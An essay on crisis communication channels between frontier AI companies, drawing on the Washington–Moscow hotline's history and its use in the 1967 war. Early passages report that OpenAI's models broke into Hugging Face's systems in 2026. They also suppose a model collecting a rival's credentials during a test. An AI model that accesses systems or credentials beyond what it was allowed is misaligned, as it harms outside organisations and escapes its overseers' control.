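# Direct communication between frontier AI companies in a crisis, and the precedent of the Washington–Moscow hotline

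## Direct channels between rivals: the terms and the companies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but a break-in, a leaked password or a badly contained model at one company can also harm another, which then needs to be warned. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a far more dangerous version of this problem in the Cold War. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, they opened a dedicated teletype line between Washington and Moscow, the first nuclear "hotline". Much of the contact between AI developers is private, so it is hard to establish how far they have anything comparable.

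### A call at two in the morning

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at company A finds a file on one of A's machines at 2 a.m. with login credentials for company B's systems. An intruder may have left the file there, or one of A's models may have collected the credentials during a test. The engineer can't check whether the credentials still work without breaking into B's systems, and only B can cancel them.

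So A needs to reach someone at B who is awake and has the authority to shut off an account before morning, or who can quickly wake somebody with that authority. B's customer-support queue won't do. B's general security address might work if anyone watches it overnight, but an intruder already inside B's network may be reading B's mail too. A also has to give B details it can act on, such as which account the credentials open, when the file appeared and whether anyone has used it. B then has to believe the warning, which may be hard because a stranger who calls at night, claims to have the company's passwords and urges staff to shut things off sounds a lot like a fraudster.

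The engineer's best option may be to text a former colleague who moved to B two years ago and still replies, in which case the warning depends on their friendship.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as the programmer Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

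### The companies and the people who run them

Six companies matter most here. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, once Altman's colleague, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes them as the three men "racing hardest to build superhuman AI".

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang is its chief AI officer. Elon Musk founded xAI, which merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk also co-founded OpenAI, and by February 2026 he was pursuing two lawsuits against Altman, according to Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* (2026).

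Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, is an unusual rival to OpenAI. It owns a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion and sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, while Mustafa Suleyman's division builds models to reduce that dependence. In October 2026 Suleyman told staff that a new Microsoft model had beaten the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in private tests, after using a quarter of the computing power for training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), relaying Business Insider, added that the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. Few competitors know that much about each other, and Microsoft and OpenAI have many ordinary business reasons to talk.

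At Google, Meta and Microsoft, the person in charge of AI does not run the company. Someone who has the number of Hassabis, Wang or Suleyman may still be a step or two away from whoever can shut down a company-wide system. A chief executive would not personally cancel a password, either. Leaders can supply trust and authority, but security staff do the work, so a channel that connects only one of these groups is incomplete.

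### Five kinds of contact

A direct channel is any way for two organisations to reach each other without an intermediary. The term covers a private text message as well as a dedicated line, so narrower terms are useful.

An informal channel depends on personal acquaintance and has no written rules or duty to answer. For example, Nadella likes to make two calls a day to the heads of other companies, including start-ups, according to Peers's column *Musk, Putin and CEO Telephone Calls* in the technology publication The Information.

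A back channel is private contact between trusted individuals alongside or instead of official communication. Suppose companies A and B are suing each other and their lawyers exchange only formal letters. If two senior researchers, one at each company, keep talking quietly with their bosses' knowledge, they are running a back channel. If the companies were on normal terms, the same conversation would be an informal channel, because it wouldn't be working around an official position.

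A hotline is a direct channel that two sides set up in advance for emergencies, with named endpoints, agreed procedures and regular tests. Walker and Facini describe the original idea as "a reliable, direct connection between governments" in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, a survey of the lines between nuclear-armed states. A chief executive's mobile number is not a hotline, because no one tests it and no one else answers when the owner is asleep or on a plane. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) argued that if even specialised emergency links between states might fail in a crisis, ordinary communications will almost surely do worse, however many phone numbers leaders have exchanged. Miller was thinking of war damage, whereas an AI company is more likely to face an intruder in its own network, but the argument for a separate line still applies fairly well.

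An information-sharing agreement is a contract that sets out what companies may tell each other about threats and flaws, and how the recipient may use that information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes every company above except SpaceXAI, signed one in March 2025. Such a contract might settle what A's engineer is free to tell B, but it doesn't by itself give the engineer a phone number for reaching B at any hour.

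A mandatory incident report is a formal notice that a law, regulation or order requires a company to send to a public authority after a qualifying event. People often confuse this with information sharing, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is largely an attempt to distinguish the two. The Forum describes sharing as continuous, multidirectional and heavily dependent on trust, whereas a report goes only from company to authority, after the incident and within a set period.

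A's report would therefore go to the authority, and Company B would hear of the danger only if the authority passed it on. A may not file a report at all. The Forum does not expect every near-miss or worrying sign to meet the reporting threshold, and credentials that A found but nobody had used might well count as a near-miss. The Forum has an obvious interest in keeping the reporting requirement narrow, because its members would have to file the reports. But even a broad duty to report would do little to help B in the first hour.

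### What a channel can do

Warning is the simplest use of a direct channel, because the message can go one way as long as someone confirms that it arrived. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to use the hotline to notify each other of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand.

Asking demands more of the other side. A wants to know whether anyone has logged in to B's systems with the stolen credentials. B may not know yet, or may know and prefer to say nothing until it has spoken to its lawyers.

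Reassurance is harder still. Suppose A tells B that nobody at A ordered the theft. A guilty company would say the same, so B will believe the message only as far as it already trusts the person who sends it. Miller cites an analysis of nuclear risk that concluded hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to have an interest in resolving the crisis. A procedure can establish that a message comes from A, but B may still doubt that it is true. This is the main reason to think that personal relations between executives would still matter after the companies had built a formal line.

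The last use is to arrange joint action. A and B might agree to cancel credentials at the same moment, preserve their logs, warn a third company and decide when to tell the public. That takes more than one call and involves people at several levels of each firm.

A direct line can carry harmful messages as well as helpful ones. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit", and during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 the two superpowers used it for both reassurance and threats. Companies would be more likely to misuse a line for commercial purposes than for threats. Two competitors with a private emergency line could also use it to discuss prices or release dates. Antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, is meant to prevent such conversations.

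### Five questions for every channel

The following questions apply equally to a teletype line from 1963 and to a text message between two chief executives.

1. Who may call? The Washington–Moscow line was for the two leaders. That gave its messages great authority, at the price of cutting most of each government out of the exchange. At an AI company the first person to see trouble is probably an engineer on a night shift, and a line for leaders alone would force that engineer to wake the chief executive before warning anybody.

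2. Who must answer? Having a telephone and having a duty to pick it up are different things. A point of contact is the named person or duty desk that receives urgent messages for an organisation. Where nobody has clear responsibility for receiving a given kind of information or acting on it, the Frontier Model Forum warns, it fails to reach the people who most need it.

3. How does the person who answers authenticate the caller, that is, check that the caller is who they claim to be? Old friends recognise each other's voice and habits, which is a real advantage of informal channels, though software that imitates voices has weakened it. Strangers need codes, a prearranged number to call back or special equipment. One proposal for governments, CATALINK, aims at secure and verifiable messages between leaders, on devices with as few components as possible. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance*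 (2020) presents it as an addition to existing hotlines.

4. What may the two sides say? Contracts, antitrust law and trade secrets all set limits, and so does custom. Simon and Simon, in a study of the Washington–Moscow line under US President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, found that the line had unwritten norms about the emotions its users expressed. Brezhnev at first responded to Carter's breaches with hints or requests for correction, and later broke the norms in return. The line survived, but a channel can evidently lose some of its value through tone alone.

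5. What happens if nobody answers? Political as well as technical failures have dogged the use of existing hotlines, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022). The remedies differ. A spare line or a second duty officer helps when equipment breaks or someone sleeps through a call. Neither helps when the other side has decided not to talk, and the caller must then find an intermediary, perhaps a government agency, or act alone. Company A can disconnect its own machine, but it can't cancel B's passwords.

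### How good the evidence is

Executives don't publish their call logs, and outsiders would see little evidence of a call that prevented an accident. The information that does become public varies a lot in quality.

Company documents and court testimony are the best evidence. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), for example, Hugging Face published a dated account, under its own name, of what it had detected. Such notices can be incomplete, partly because companies choose what to include. Hugging Face also did not know who was responsible for the breach when it published this one, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

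Courts can force companies to disclose messages they would never have volunteered. The archive Internal Tech Emails holds more than 65 documents from Musk v. Altman, including a friendly exchange from November 2015 in which Musk and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, consider "Cogito" as a name for the new organisation. The participants did not write these emails for an audience, so the emails are unusually good evidence of how they dealt with each other at the time. However, they are a selection, because they became public through a lawsuit between people who had fallen out. Stock market listings may add evidence of this quality, because listed companies have to publish regular filings. SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, as Parekh (2026) recorded in *AI*.

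On-the-record interviews come next. Zuckerberg and Wang described on a podcast how a phone call between them led to Meta's superintelligence laboratory, an account that Witman (2026) retold in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Both men know what happened on the call, but they now work together and have strong reason to present it favorably.

Anonymous reporting ranks lowest. Axios introduced a remark about what Zuckerberg was working on with "We hear", which gives readers nothing to check. Such a claim may be accurate, and is often the only evidence available, but it needs to be labelled as anonymous every time it appears. Second-hand portraits need similar care. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, writes that Amodei "deeply distrusts" Altman, but the article openly distils the journalist Kevin Roose's book and interviews. This is decent evidence of bad feeling, but it doesn't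 show whether Amodei would take an urgent call from Altman.

The lack of a public record of contact between two companies proves little about whether they have communicated. Public records are patchy even for governments. Miller describes public information about the Washington–Moscow hotline as uneven, although historians can now read the messages from 1967.

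## How the Washington–Moscow hotline was set up and how it worked

In October 1962 the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union had no quick and private way to reach each other. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the US Navy was stopping ships bound for the island. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were bargaining over the missiles in letters sent through their embassies.

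### Half a day for a letter

On October 26, at 4:43 p.m. in Moscow and 9:43 a.m. in Washington, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev. In it he hinted that Soviet military specialists could leave Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. Embassy staff translated the letter, encoded it and cabled it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m., according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*. The White House had the text at 9:15 p.m., according to the headnote to Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962).

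The message had taken eleven and a half hours to arrive. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m., which was noon in Washington, so the translation probably took a little over two hours. Encoding, sending and decoding about 3,000 words took the rest of the time. A few words were lost along the way, leaving the phrase "the fate of the world understanding", which someone later had to correct.

Khrushchev's next letter arrived within minutes because Moscow radio broadcast it. The broadcast began at 5 p.m. on October 27 (10 a.m. in Washington), just as the embassy received the Russian text. Kennedy was meeting his advisers and read the letter aloud as pieces of it came in.

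In this tougher letter, Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. Kennedy had wanted those missiles out for over a year because he thought they were obsolete, but he complained that a public demand left him no chance to talk to the Turks privately. Before the meeting ended, the Turkish government had told the press that the idea was inconceivable.

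Kennedy's advisers now had two incompatible offers and had to guess why. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that hard-liners in Moscow had published their own terms to wreck Khrushchev's private offer. Intelligence analysts thought it more likely that the Soviet leaders had come to expect an American attack on the bases and wanted to prevent it.

Even simple facts had to go through third parties. When an official pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended, Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, to tell Soviet diplomats in New York. That afternoon Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigation error and that Soviet fighters had taken off in response. Moscow might have taken the flight for reconnaissance before an attack. Kennedy decided to keep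 the incident quiet unless the Soviets publicised it, and the summary of the meeting mentions no plan to explain it to them. A quick private message saying that the pilot had lost his way would have been useful, and the hotline's designers later had a similar purpose in mind.

### The reporter and the president's brother

Both sides also used back channels, which were faster than the embassies but harder to trust. On October 26 Alexander Fomin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, urgently invited John Scali, an ABC television correspondent, to lunch. Fomin asked whether Washington might accept a deal in which the Soviets dismantled the bases under UN supervision and the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. He also gave Scali a home telephone number.

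Scali returned at 7:45 that evening with an encouraging answer. Fomin asked several times whether it came from high sources, and Scali said it came from very high ones. Fomin had only Scali's word for this. Kennedy also lacked confirmation, and told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that reports of such an offer were "rather unofficial and unreliable".

The other back channel ran through the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy was known to have influence with the president, but his authority was not always clear. On October 23 he visited the Soviet embassy and told Dobrynin that he had come on his own, not on the president's instructions. *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), his report of the visit, describes this statement as one of the points he had made "as you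 suggested".

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin held their decisive meeting on October 27, hours after an American pilot was shot down and killed over Cuba. Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him at the Justice Department half an hour later. At 8:05 the State Department cabled the president's formal reply to Moscow. It had also given the text to the Soviet embassy and the press. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, calls this a "dual strategy". The letter dealt with Cuba, while Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a secret assurance about Turkey.

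Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin left different accounts of that assurance. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the missiles from Turkey, but needed four to five months and could say nothing about it in public. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

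Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), written three days later for the secretary of state, says there was "no deal of this kind". However, the typescript contains a crossed-out sentence in which Kennedy mentions "four or five months" and says he was sure the matter could be resolved, which supports Dobrynin's version. Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) also supports it, reporting that Kennedy confirmed the understanding on October 30 but declined to put it in writing. Secrecy made the concession possible, but it also left the US government with a misleading record of what its own envoy had promised.

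The back channel saved only limited time because Dobrynin still had to send Moscow a coded telegram. On October 28 Khrushchev announced by radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Dobrynin's instructions to give Robert Kennedy the same news were held up at the telegraph station and reached him an hour and a half after the broadcast, as Dobrynin (1962) explained in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*. President Kennedy replied at once, before the official text of Khrushchev's message had arrived, according to *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962).

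### From proposal to agreement

The idea of a direct line was several years old by then. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied nuclear strategy, had argued for one. Gerard Smith, who headed policy planning at the State Department, had proposed links between the two capitals. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, lobbied both candidates in the 1960 presidential election and then Khrushchev. Others in the State Department, the US military and the Kremlin objected, and the proposals were not adopted.

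Both governments had formally proposed better communications before the crisis, according to the official American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty. In July the Soviet Union added a similar measure to its own draft. But each measure was part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviets would not separate theirs from the rest.

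The crisis gave both sides a reason to negotiate the communications link separately from the rest of the package. On December 12, 1962, the United States submitted a paper in Geneva proposing several measures against accidental war, which the two countries could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on April 5, 1963, as Miller recounts. Charles Stelle for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union signed the memorandum on June 20, and the line opened on August 30. The process took less than nine months, even though the two governments had failed for years to agree on arms control.

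President Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" in a statement on June 20, 1963. The Republican Party complained in its 1964 platform that the administration had opened a hot line with a sworn enemy before it had one with a friend.

### What the two governments promised

The main text of the memorandum is only a few sentences long. The link is "for use in time of emergency", a phrase the two governments left undefined. Each government is responsible for the equipment on its own territory. It must keep the link working continuously and promptly deliver to its own leader any message from the other leader.

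An annex specifies the route, the machines, the spare parts and how the two countries would divide the cost. The Soviet Union paid to lease the circuit from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost between Helsinki and London. For the radio circuit, each side paid for the messages it sent, so neither had to pay the other.

The annex also required each government to designate an agency to run its end of the line. The two agencies could settle technical questions and improve procedures by mutual agreement, without new negotiations between diplomats. That provision probably mattered a good deal later, because it made specific agencies responsible for maintaining the line when there was no crisis.

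### How a message travelled

The hotline linked teleprinters rather than telephones. These machines send typed text along a telegraph circuit and print it at the other end. The designers chose text because they feared that leaders would misunderstand speech. A live call between Kennedy and Khrushchev would have depended on interpreters working under extreme pressure. A written message gives the sender time to choose words and the recipient time to study them, and it leaves both sides with the same record. Voice calls may also be unclear even when both speakers share a language. The American transcript of Kennedy's call with Macmillan on October 26 has "garbled" in place of many of the prime minister's remarks, although the fault may have been in the recording.

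Washington sent its messages in English and Moscow sent its messages in Russian, so each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet. The recipient translated the messages. This let leaders write in a familiar language and control the original wording, while the other side could use translators it trusted and check the original when a phrase seemed odd.

A machine encrypted each message before it left the building, using a one-time tape, a paper tape punched with random characters. Teleprinters represented each character as five pulses, each on or off. The machine compared each pulse of the message with the corresponding pulse on the tape, and sent "on" if they differed and "off" if they matched. At the other end, a machine with an identical tape repeated the comparison to recover the original message. If the tape is truly random, at least as long as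 the message, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper can't break the code, because every possible message of that length fits the intercepted signal equally well.

The encryption's security depended entirely on the tapes, so neither rival had to show the other any of its more sensitive cipher technology. The machine, which the Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* lists as the ETCRRM, came from Norway, and the United States sold four sets to the Soviet Union. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other government's embassy in its own capital, which sent them home. The tapes travelled by this slow diplomatic route in advance, in calm conditions, so that crisis messages would not have to.

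The encrypted signal travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The circuit was full duplex, so both sides could send at once. A second circuit went by radio through Tangier in Morocco. Operators normally used the radio circuit to coordinate their work, and could switch messages to it if the cable failed. A bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

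At the standard teleprinter speed of about 66 words a minute, a letter as long as Khrushchev's of October 26 would have taken about 45 minutes to print. Translation would have added time, but the wait would still have been far shorter than in 1962.

The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. By 1988 teams worked there in eight-hour shifts, each with a sergeant or someone of similar rank to look after the equipment and an officer fluent in Russian to translate. They sent both the Russian text and the translation to the White House Situation Room. If a message pointed to an immediate disaster, such as an accidental missile launch, the team would telephone the gist to the duty officer there, who could brief the president before the full translation was ready.

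The operators tested the line every hour, with Washington sending a message in even hours and Moscow in odd ones. The first transmission, in August 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet. It puzzled the Soviets. Later American tests included passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The tests checked that the equipment worked and that someone at each end was awake and paying attention.

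Films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, both from 1964, did much to create the popular image of a red telephone on the president's desk. American and Russian presidents do speak by telephone and video, but not over the hotline. The closest thing to a red telephone in this history is the White House number that Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin ten months before the hotline opened.

### Satellites, fax and email

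The two governments have replaced nearly all of the original equipment. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which would avoid the long overland route. Under the annex to that agreement, they kept the old circuits running until the agencies at both ends agreed to drop them. This was sensible because the satellite circuits did not start operating until 1978.

In May 1983, after a study ordered by Congress on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union held four rounds of talks, which ended in July 1984 with an exchange of notes, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984). Fax was much faster than the teleprinter and could also carry maps, charts and drawings. In a dispute over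 where a ship or an aircraft had been, a map might replace several messages.

The encryption principle stayed the same, but a small processor now combined the fax signal with random data from floppy disks. The United States supplied the disks for both sides until the Soviets could make their own. This required less trust than it might seem, because both ends of such a link must hold the same key anyway. Under the agreement, the operators also had a separate text connection, with a printer to keep a record, so that they could arrange transmissions without mixing their own remarks into the leaders' messages.

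The fax service opened in 1986, and the two sides shut down the teleprinters two years later, after a long trial of the new machines. Since January 2008 the hotline has been a dedicated computer network. Leaders' messages travel by email, and the operators coordinate by chat. Each new system has kept the main features of the 1963 hotline: written messages, a separate connection for the operators, and more than one route.

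### A second line for routine notices

A hotline message comes from one leader to another, so the recipient is likely to assume that something is badly wrong. This makes the hotline a poor channel for routine business. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the Soviets asked Washington to stop using it for ordinary communications.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, linked by their own connection. The American center is part of the State Department. Its staff exchange notices required by arms control agreements. At first these were mainly notices of missile launches, but later they covered more than 16 treaties and agreements. A notice goes from one duty desk to the other in a known format. No president needs to write or read it, and its arrival does not cause alarm.

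The centers are in some ways a closer model for AI companies than the hotline. The engineer in the earlier example needs someone on duty at company B who will recognise the kind of message, confirm receipt and pass it on to the right colleague. A leader would get involved only if the staff on duty could not settle the matter, or if it required a decision such as shutting down a whole service.

### The five questions applied to the hotline

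Each government is required to deliver a hotline message only if it comes from the other's head of government. The American paper of December 1962 suggested reserving the line for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation, but argued against listing in advance the situations that would qualify. In 1971 the two sides did list some, including an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of war.

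Each government must always have someone ready to receive a hotline message and must pass it to its leader, but the leader may take an hour to reply or not reply at all. A stricter rule would have been hard to enforce and might have produced hasty answers. A company that needs a password cancelled, however, would need a response.

The tapes largely solved authentication, because someone who broke into the circuit without the right tape could produce only gibberish at the other end. However, a readable message proved only that it came from the other government's terminal, so each side had to trust the other to control who used it. This was still far better than the situation of Fomin, who could only keep asking Scali how high the message came from.

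The memorandum does not limit what leaders may send, whether reassurance, questions or threats. The operators have still been careful with their test messages. American staff avoided any text that might seem to carry a hidden meaning, and ruled out *Winnie-the-Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia.

The hourly tests should reveal an equipment failure before a crisis, and the operators can switch to another circuit. The memorandum has no remedy if a leader chooses not to answer. The caller would then have to rely on ambassadors, intermediaries and public broadcasts, as in 1962.

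## The Washington–Moscow hotline in crises, from 1967 to the present

For almost four years the hotline carried little apart from tests and New Year's greetings. Then, on June 5, 1967, Israel attacked Egypt, and over the next six days Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages. These messages are the best evidence of how the line works under pressure, because the US government has published the texts, often with the minute at which operators sent, received and translated them. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) noted that scholars did not have ready access to any other hotline correspondence.

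### Twenty messages in six days

The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States was friendly to Israel, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a private website, lists all 20 messages. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent nine, and President Lyndon Johnson sent 10. The remaining American message was a copy of a telegram that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had already sent to the Soviet foreign minister.

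| Date | Washington time | Sender | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 7:47 a.m. | Kosygin | Wants the fighting to end; asks Johnson to influence Israel |
| | 8:15 a.m. | Rusk | Copy of the earlier telegram |
| | 8:57 a.m. | Johnson | Supports action in the UN Security Council |
| June 6 | 5:34 a.m. | Kosygin | Demands a ceasefire and Israeli withdrawal |
| | 10:03 a.m. | Johnson | Urges a ceasefire; denies that US forces are involved |
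| | 6:07 p.m. | Kosygin | Accepts a simple ceasefire |
| | 8:23 p.m. | Johnson | Confirms that the Security Council has voted for it |
| June 7 | 8:18 a.m. | Kosygin | Sets out the Soviet position |
| | 11:18 a.m. | Johnson | Protests again at false charges against the US |
| June 8 | 9:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Demands Israeli withdrawal |
| | 11:17 a.m. | Johnson | Explains why US aircraft are flying toward the USS Liberty |
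| | 12:01 p.m. | Johnson | Answers Kosygin's morning message |
| | 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin | Has passed the Liberty notice to Egypt |
| | 3:58 p.m. | Johnson | Thanks Kosygin; gives the casualties |
| June 10 | 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Threatens action, "including military" |
| | 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Reports Israeli assurances of a ceasefire |
| | 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Disputes them |
| | 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Asks whether Moscow has pressed Syria to stop |
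| | 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Has contacted Damascus |
| | 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | Notes that the fighting is ending |

Most of these times are when operators sent the messages. The times for Rusk's telegram and Johnson's first message of June 6 come from the White House diary and may be a little early.

### The first message

Kosygin's first message reached the Pentagon at 7:59 a.m., about six hours after the Six-Day War began. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, then discovered that the American terminal was in his own building and had the line extended to the White House. Hourly tests over four years had checked the machines and the operators, but evidently no one had settled how the president would use the line.

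Kosygin began by asking whether Johnson was at the machine, which encryption could not confirm. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was helping to handle the messages in Washington. He recalled the following year that the Soviet side had asked this more than once, according to a State Department record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

Thompson also remembered a small mishap with Johnson's reply. The American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's message used that form of address, and the Soviets wondered whether he was making fun of them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador who had dealt with Robert Kennedy in 1962, was at the Moscow end and knew the Americans well enough to guess what had happened.

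Simon and Simon are suspicious of the first message. Neither side had used the line from May 12 to June 4, while Egypt closed a vital shipping route to Israel and war came visibly closer. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters in late May through ordinary diplomatic channels, but Moscow did not answer Johnson's last appeal. When Kosygin did use the hotline, he proposed nothing specific and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. He had also inspected the equipment before the war and remarked that he might need it soon. Simon and Simon infer that the Soviets had drafted the message in advance, perhaps to gain time for their allies. This is plausible but far from proved, and they concede that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread.

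### When the leaders outran their diplomats

On June 6 Egyptian radio claimed that American and British aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet media repeated such charges. "I was puzzled, Mr. Chairman," Johnson wrote in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. He pointed out that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were.

American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. The planes had not, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials spent several more days rebutting an accusation that Moscow no longer believed. On June 10, Johnson was still asking Kosygin for a public correction.

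The same day's negotiations exposed a different weakness, in Moscow's communication with its own UN ambassador. Kosygin wanted a ceasefire together with an Israeli withdrawal. Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors had begun meeting at the UN in New York, where the Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, was working from outdated instructions. A deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming. Fedorenko then accepted a ceasefire with no withdrawal. Thompson believed the Americans would probably have agreed to include withdrawal, and that the Russians "suffered from a communications problem".

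Simon and Simon conclude that a fast line between leaders loses much of its value if the people below them can't keep up. They also consider written messages a clumsy way for heads of government to negotiate. Both points apply to companies. Two chief executives might agree by text message within a minute to shut off an account, while the engineers who have to do it are still waiting for instructions.

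### The notice about the USS Liberty

At about 8 a.m. Washington time on June 8, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in international waters off Egypt. The US Sixth Fleet did not know who was attacking. At 9:39 its commander authorised pilots from two carriers to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the ship, according to the cables reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. American warplanes were about to fly toward Egypt, which had accused the United States two days earlier of bombing it.

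A State Department official, Foy Kohler, telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington at 10:15 to explain the flight. Half an hour later Washington learned that Israel had admitted the attack and apologised. Johnson approved a hotline message at 11:00, and the operators sent it at 11:17. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft's "sole purpose" was to investigate, and that he hoped Kosygin would inform the "proper parties", meaning Egypt, which had just broken off relations with Washington.

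Moscow received the message at 11:24. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed it to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The exchange is the strongest case for the hotline in the published record. It took 63 minutes in all and got a warning to a government that the Americans could no longer easily reach. Thompson called it a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

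But the notice was inaccurate. The Office of the Historian acknowledges that the aircraft had orders to defend the ship and destroy its attackers. They were also no longer on their way, since the fleet had recalled them 37 minutes before the message went out. The notes to Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* give the time of the recall as 10:40. Johnson was probably not lying, since his adviser Walt Rostow had told him that the planes were on reconnaissance. But Kosygin couldn't have known that, and if Soviet observers had seen the aircraft open fire, the notice would have looked like a trick.

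Even the American account of the episode was confused within a day. Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* reproduces Rusk's June 9 testimony, in which he told senators that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented" when it thought the attackers were probably Egyptian. But Johnson's message had named Israel as the attacker. Rusk may have been thinking of Kohler's first telephone call.

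The Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the Liberty the previous evening to stay at least 100 miles from the coast, but a series of errors kept the order from reaching the ship. Almost eleven hours after the order was issued, the ship still had not received it, although Washington could get a message to the Kremlin in seven minutes. An AI company with an excellent line to its rivals could fail in the same way if its own security team doesn't know what another team is running.

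### The warning of June 10

By June 10 the fighting had largely stopped except in Syria, where Israeli forces were advancing on the Golan Heights. Kosygin's message that morning took 17 minutes to get from the Moscow terminal to Johnson, who saw a rough translation at 9:05. Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would make "an independent decision" that might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". He threatened to take necessary actions, "including military", and ended by asking for Johnson's views.

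Thompson checked that the words "including military" were in the Russian text. Because the Americans had the original, they could rule out a translation error without asking Moscow.

Johnson's advisers debated whether the Soviets really meant to intervene or were testing the Americans. A very polite answer might have looked like a retreat, but Johnson replied calmly. He told Kosygin that Israel had promised overnight to stop firing, and that the US ambassador there had just reported that the Israelis believed the firing was over. Washington had no means of reaching the Syrian government, so Johnson hoped Kosygin would press it to stop too.

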